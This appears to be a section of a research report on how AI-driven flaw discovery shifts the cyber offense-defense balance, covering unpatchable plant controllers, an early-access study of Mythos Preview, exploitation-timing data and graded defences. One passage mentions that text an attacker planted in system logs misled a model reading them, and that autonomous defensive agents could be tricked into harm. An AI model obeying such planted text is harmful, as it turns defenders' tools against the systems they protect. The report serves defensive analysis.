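### Equipment that can't stop or has no fix

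A waterworks may have no spare for the controller that runs its main pump. Engineers have to test an update on the same model of controller with the plant's own program before they install it, and installing it usually means stopping the controller. If the plant can install updates only during a yearly maintenance shutdown, and fixes come out evenly through the year, it installs each fix an average of six months after release, and sometimes nearly twelve. If the manufacturer wrote each fix in a day instead of three months, the plant's average exposure after a flaw is reported would fall only from about nine months to six.

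Shorter disclosure deadlines make the wait more dangerous. If a researcher publishes a flaw after 30 days, attackers could have the details for most of a year before the plant's next shutdown. Allowances for critical infrastructure, such as those in Anthropic's policy, only reduce this problem, because others may find the flaw anyway.

Some devices will never get a fix because their manufacturer has stopped supporting them or gone out of business. In the queue model, their repair capacity is zero, so every known flaw stays open until somebody replaces the device. A controller may run for twenty years, and AI systems could find many flaws in it during that time. Reporting these flaws helps operators decide which controllers to replace first, but it can't protect the ones they have to keep.

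The usual advice is to isolate such equipment, for example by disconnecting it from the internet and letting only a few specified computers send it commands. Lbath and colleagues found government guidance recommending this but no study measuring how well it works. The July 2026 attacks on American water systems provide some indirect evidence in its favour, because the attackers went after equipment exposed to the internet. Isolation would have closed that route without anyone updating a controller. It would do less against an attacker who took over one of the permitted computers, and a plant has to keep at least one for its engineers to work.

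## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier research that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some arguments on each side and weaken others, and finds no single answer. Most of the arguments depend on assumptions that hold only for some systems. For example, a waterworks that can install fixes only once a year may fare very differently against the same AI-equipped attackers than a company that can update its own servers in a day.

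### The case for each side

Defenders can start first because the owner of a program has its source code and can search each new version before releasing it. Once users install a fix, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw, even if they had found it earlier and kept it secret. Defenders can also use as much computing as they can afford on their own networks. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software there, while an intruder would risk detection by scanning it in place or sending it elsewhere. Defenders lose that advantage with open-source software, which attackers can search on their own machines.

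Attackers, however, need only one flaw that works, and this helps them more when there are more flaws to find. Suppose both sides search the same program with the same tools, and defenders make nine runs for every one by attackers. Defenders would then find any particular flaw first about 90% of the time. If the tools can find *m* flaws, the chance that defenders find all of them first is 0.9ᵐ, which is 35% for 10 flaws and 0.5% for 50.

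Attackers may also need a flaw in each of several barriers, such as a browser's page-handling code, its sandbox and the operating system. They would win at least one race at every barrier only 28% of the time if each of three barriers had 10 flaws, but 98% of the time if each had 50. The calculation assumes the races are independent, but it shows why a head start and layers of defence help much more when flaws are sparse.

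Even when defenders find a flaw first, their fix shows attackers where it was. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview used public fixes to write browser exploits within hours. In another, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. Publishing a fix therefore helps defenders more than attackers only if most users install it before an exploit is ready.

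Attackers also don't have to keep anything running. An attacker whose agent crashes a server by mistake loses one target, but a defender whose agent shuts down the wrong server causes the kind of outage the agent was supposed to prevent. Defenders could match the speed of attacks by letting AI agents respond to intrusions without approval, but Lohn warns that attackers might trick such agents into doing harm. In one test cited by Lbath and colleagues, AI systems sorting security alerts missed at least 40% of those caused by attacks. In another, text an attacker had planted in a system's logs misled the model reading them.

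### A cloud service, a library and a water utility

| | Cloud service | Open-source library | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can easily search the code | Its owner | Anyone | The equipment's manufacturer |
| Who can study a fix | Its owner | Anyone | Anyone who obtains the update |
| Typical time to install a fix | Hours to days | Weeks to months, through other products | Up to a year, or never |
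| Fallback | Backups, or switching off a feature | None of its own | Running the plant by hand |

A cloud service is the best case for defenders. Its owner can install a fix on every server, and attackers receive no new version to compare with the old one. AI-driven discovery probably helps the owner more than it helps attackers, although one missed flaw could expose every customer, and customers can still misconfigure their own accounts.

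Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a library like Quillview depends partly on people other than the maintainer. Attackers can run the same search on the same code, and they can read a fix months before a hospital installs it. If the maintainer searches each version before release and products that use the library install fixes automatically, defenders could gain more. If the maintainer already has a repair backlog, more discovery mostly gives attackers more vulnerabilities to exploit.

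A water utility gains least from finding software flaws, because its staff can't fix the controllers themselves. But defenders can also limit the damage an attacker could do, for example by keeping manual controls and leaving some equipment off the network. This protection doesn't depend on finding and fixing each flaw before attackers exploit it. Lohn warns that automation could weaken this protection if new equipment has no manual controls or staff forget how to use them.

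AI could still help the utility defend its office network. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations could configure their defences as well as large ones do, and might even become harder targets because they have less to attack. The utility would need someone to run the tools and act on the advice.

### What early access to Mythos Preview changed

Project Glasswing offers a partial test of the argument that defenders gain more. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May 2026. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms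 barred these firms from all its models throughout the study, whereas other companies might have gained access when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

The study covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. It asks whether the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew faster than the Chinese firms' after access began, using the model

log(1 + *N*) = firm's usual level + general level that month + *β* × access,

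where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a month. The first two terms remove lasting differences between firms and changes that affected all of them. The estimate of *β* was 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 a month each, so Mosk puts the effect at about 36 extra disclosures per firm.

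| Kind of vulnerability | Rise relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | about 120% |
| High-impact (potential damage above the median) | about 150% |
| Exploitable remotely without an account | about 110% |
| Complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm | about 105% |
| Memory errors | about 90% |

The rise therefore extended beyond minor flaws and the memory errors that AI systems can most easily prove. Most of it came from recently registered flaws, so the firms were probably not just publishing old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22.

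Repairs did not slow down either, at least for the flaws Mosk could observe. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative about as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. But these figures cover only flaws that had become public. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, while the estimated effect is only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. Many flaws may still have been waiting for a fix.

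#### How much of the rise was due to access

Anthropic did not choose the 13 organisations at random. They are mostly very large American companies, which might have increased their use of AI in 2026 anyway. Mosk tested several alternative comparisons:

| Comparison | Estimated rise |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | about 120% |
| Only 27 Chinese technology companies identified by name | about 90% |
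| Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 | about 63% |
| 26 large firms from outside China, up to May 2026 | about 40% |
| Chinese firms, pretending that access began a year earlier | None |

The lack of an effect a year earlier is reassuring. But Chinese firms could not use Opus 4.6 either, so the separate effect from February means that part of the 120% may reflect access to Anthropic's models in general. The 40% covers only the first two months after the launch, when the rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest, at about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second.

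Outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, yet their reports to the average Glasswing firm roughly tripled, from 18 to 54 a month. They account for about 42% of the total increase and the firms' own teams for about a third, while the finders of the rest are unknown. Other AI tools therefore probably contributed a good deal. But the firms' own teams went from 4 credited findings a month to 32, an eightfold rise that is harder to explain without better tools inside the companies.

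China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Vendors there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the rules restrict what researchers can share abroad. If the authorities had started holding back more flaws in April 2026, the Glasswing firms would have seemed to pull ahead. Mosk found no sign of this, as public disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, but public data would not include flaws that never reached a database.

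With only 13 organisations, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the rise is still at least about 100% when any one of them is left out. Early access very likely helped these companies find more flaws, although 120% probably overstates what Mythos Preview added on its own.

#### Whether attackers lost anything

Of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The share exploited within a month of disclosure had been 1.4%, and it fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share can fall even if attackers exploit just as many flaws, as long as the firms disclose more. For example, if monthly disclosures rose from 300 to 600 and attackers still exploited 6.5 of them, the share would halve.

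Mosk therefore found no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws or that early discovery had left them with fewer flaws to use. The data are too sparse to detect a moderate change in either direction. Any benefit might also take longer to appear, since most of the zero-days attackers used in those months had probably been developed before the launch.

Some of the gain may have spread to other companies. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Their reports to Glasswing firms may already have been declining, but the researchers don't seem to have stopped looking for flaws.

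### How soon attacks follow disclosure

If AI were helping attackers more than defenders, attacks might start sooner after a flaw becomes public. Lbath and colleagues checked this using the US agency CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Among flaws that CISA added within 90 days of the CVE record, they found a median delay of 2 to 5 days between record and listing in each year since 2022. CISA listed 24–30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend over time.

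Figures from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, seem to contradict this. The average time it reports between a patch and the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated −7 days in 2025. The negative average could mean that attacks typically started before the patch, or that a few very early attacks pulled the average down.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published in September 2026, provides a third measure. The group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026).

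| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing | 2–5 days every year since 2022 |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | From 63 days to −7 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Exploited vulnerabilities per month | From 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in January–August 2026 |

All three can be right. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, one of them 60 days before its patch and the others 1, 3, 5 and 16 days after. The mean time from patch to exploitation is −7 days, but the median is 3 days. Mandiant also measures from the patch, while the CISA figure starts from the CVE record, and the patch and the record may come out on different days. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain it.

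Google's count measures how many flaws attackers exploit, not how soon they start exploiting them. If attackers exploited twice as many flaws, each after the same delay, the count would double and the median delay would stay the same. The count could also rise because more flaws are becoming public. Google's figure for monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

Google's count suggests that attackers are getting more out of published fixes. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals shows that flaws first exploited after a patch was available rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare product versions and study patches because this is easier than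 finding new zero-days, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

These sources even define "zero-day" differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses it for a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is public. Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day if evidence of an attack was public by the day its CVE record appeared. Suppose a company releases a patch on Monday, attackers exploit the flaw and someone publicly reports the attack on Wednesday, and the CVE record appears on Friday. Mosk would count the flaw as a zero-day, but Google would not.

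#### Two readings of the flat timing

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and a listed attack has not shortened. Defenders may have handled many more findings without falling behind. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways that the catalogues don't record. The records can't distinguish between these two explanations.

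The steady repair times in Mosk's study and at the Zero Day Initiative fit the first explanation, but defenders have not kept up at every stage. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers who wanted to move faster would therefore have had plenty of known flaws to exploit.

That makes the second explanation more likely for the period covered. Public exploit code also appeared later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. No source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI, but some of its use will go undetected. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios that for every zero-day the group could trace to AI there were "probably many more".

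The flat median is also weak evidence about the present, because the 2026 data include only records published up to mid-July, and British officials described a marked rise in AI-driven attacks from September. The median may not have much room to fall either. If CISA takes a day or two to confirm and list an attack, cutting the attackers' preparation from a day to an hour would barely change it.

### Stopping classes of flaw or one flaw at a time

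In the race example, defenders who made nine runs for each attacker run had a 0.5% chance of finding all 50 flaws first. To raise that chance to 35% by searching alone, they would need about 47 runs for each attacker run. They could also reach 35% with the original nine runs if they wrote the program so that it had only 10 flaws. Defences that prevent whole classes of flaw are therefore especially valuable when searching becomes cheap for everyone.

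Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences. They rated evidence as strong if it showed a measured improvement in security in large-scale use, was confirmed by a second organisation or over several years, and did not come only from a vendor. They rated it as moderate if someone other than a vendor had measured a result on real software, and they rated everything else as weak. The table shows seven of the 15 defences.

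| Defence | What it stops | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Most memory errors in code written in them | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 | Strong |
| Smaller attack surface | Any flaw in code that attackers can no longer reach | Tailoring an operating system's core to its task removed 50–85% of its attack surface | Moderate |
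| Compartmentalization | The spread of damage from a flaw | Reports of flaws that let websites bypass Chrome's barriers between them fell from 9 to 2 in six months | Moderate |
| Automatic updates | One known flaw at a time | Silent updates reached half of vulnerable machines in 27 days, against 41 for manual ones | Moderate |
| Scanning one's own code | One flaw at a time | Three vendors released many times more fixes | Moderate |
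| Formal verification with AI | Every failure of the kind that the proof covers | Proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash on inputs within set limits | Weak |
| Restricted model access | No flaws, but it may delay attackers | No measured effect on misuse | Weak |

The grades describe how well each defence works in general, because none of the evidence comes from tests against AI attackers. Researchers have tested decoy flaws on AI agents, but decoys are not among the 15 graded defences.

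**Memory-safe languages** check each use of memory automatically. If Quillview's developer had used one, an overlong title would have caused an error instead of overwriting other data. Memory flaws fell from 76% to under 20% of all flaws in Android. That share would also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common, but the drop is large. The protection applies mainly to new code. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI has so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C, an older language, to a safe one. Translation would also leave many flaws in place, probably including most of those that curl confirmed in 2026.

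**A smaller attack surface** means less code that an outsider can reach. If Linux document viewers had not included the obscure library DjVuLibre by default, its critical flaw would have threatened far fewer people, even if nobody had found it. AI may make it easier to remove such code. One vendor used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program. Removing code may also remove a feature that somebody needs.

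**Compartmentalization** limits the damage from flaws that remain. Chrome, for example, runs different websites in separate processes, so an attacker who takes over one page needs a second flaw to get at another site's data. This helps less if the barriers have many flaws, as in the three-barrier example, or if one stolen password opens several compartments.

**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test, but it covers only that requirement. For example, a program proven never to crash could still show one employee another's salary. Verified systems have failed mostly where they connect to unverified software. AI has made proofs much cheaper to write, but the evidence in the table comes from a single vendor.

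Automatic updates and scanning deal with flaws one at a time, so their value depends on keeping up with new discoveries. They are still necessary because nobody can rewrite all existing software soon. An operator can turn on automatic updates today, so in the short term they are more useful than a better programming language for the next version, but they are a poor fit for a waterworks whose controllers can't stop running.

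**Restricted model access** can only give other defences more time, since open-weight models have followed restricted ones within months. It also leaves out some defenders, such as the Chinese firms in Mosk's comparison group. Attackers have taken over large numbers of the routers and cameras these firms make, and the firms could not use Mythos Preview to look for the flaws first.
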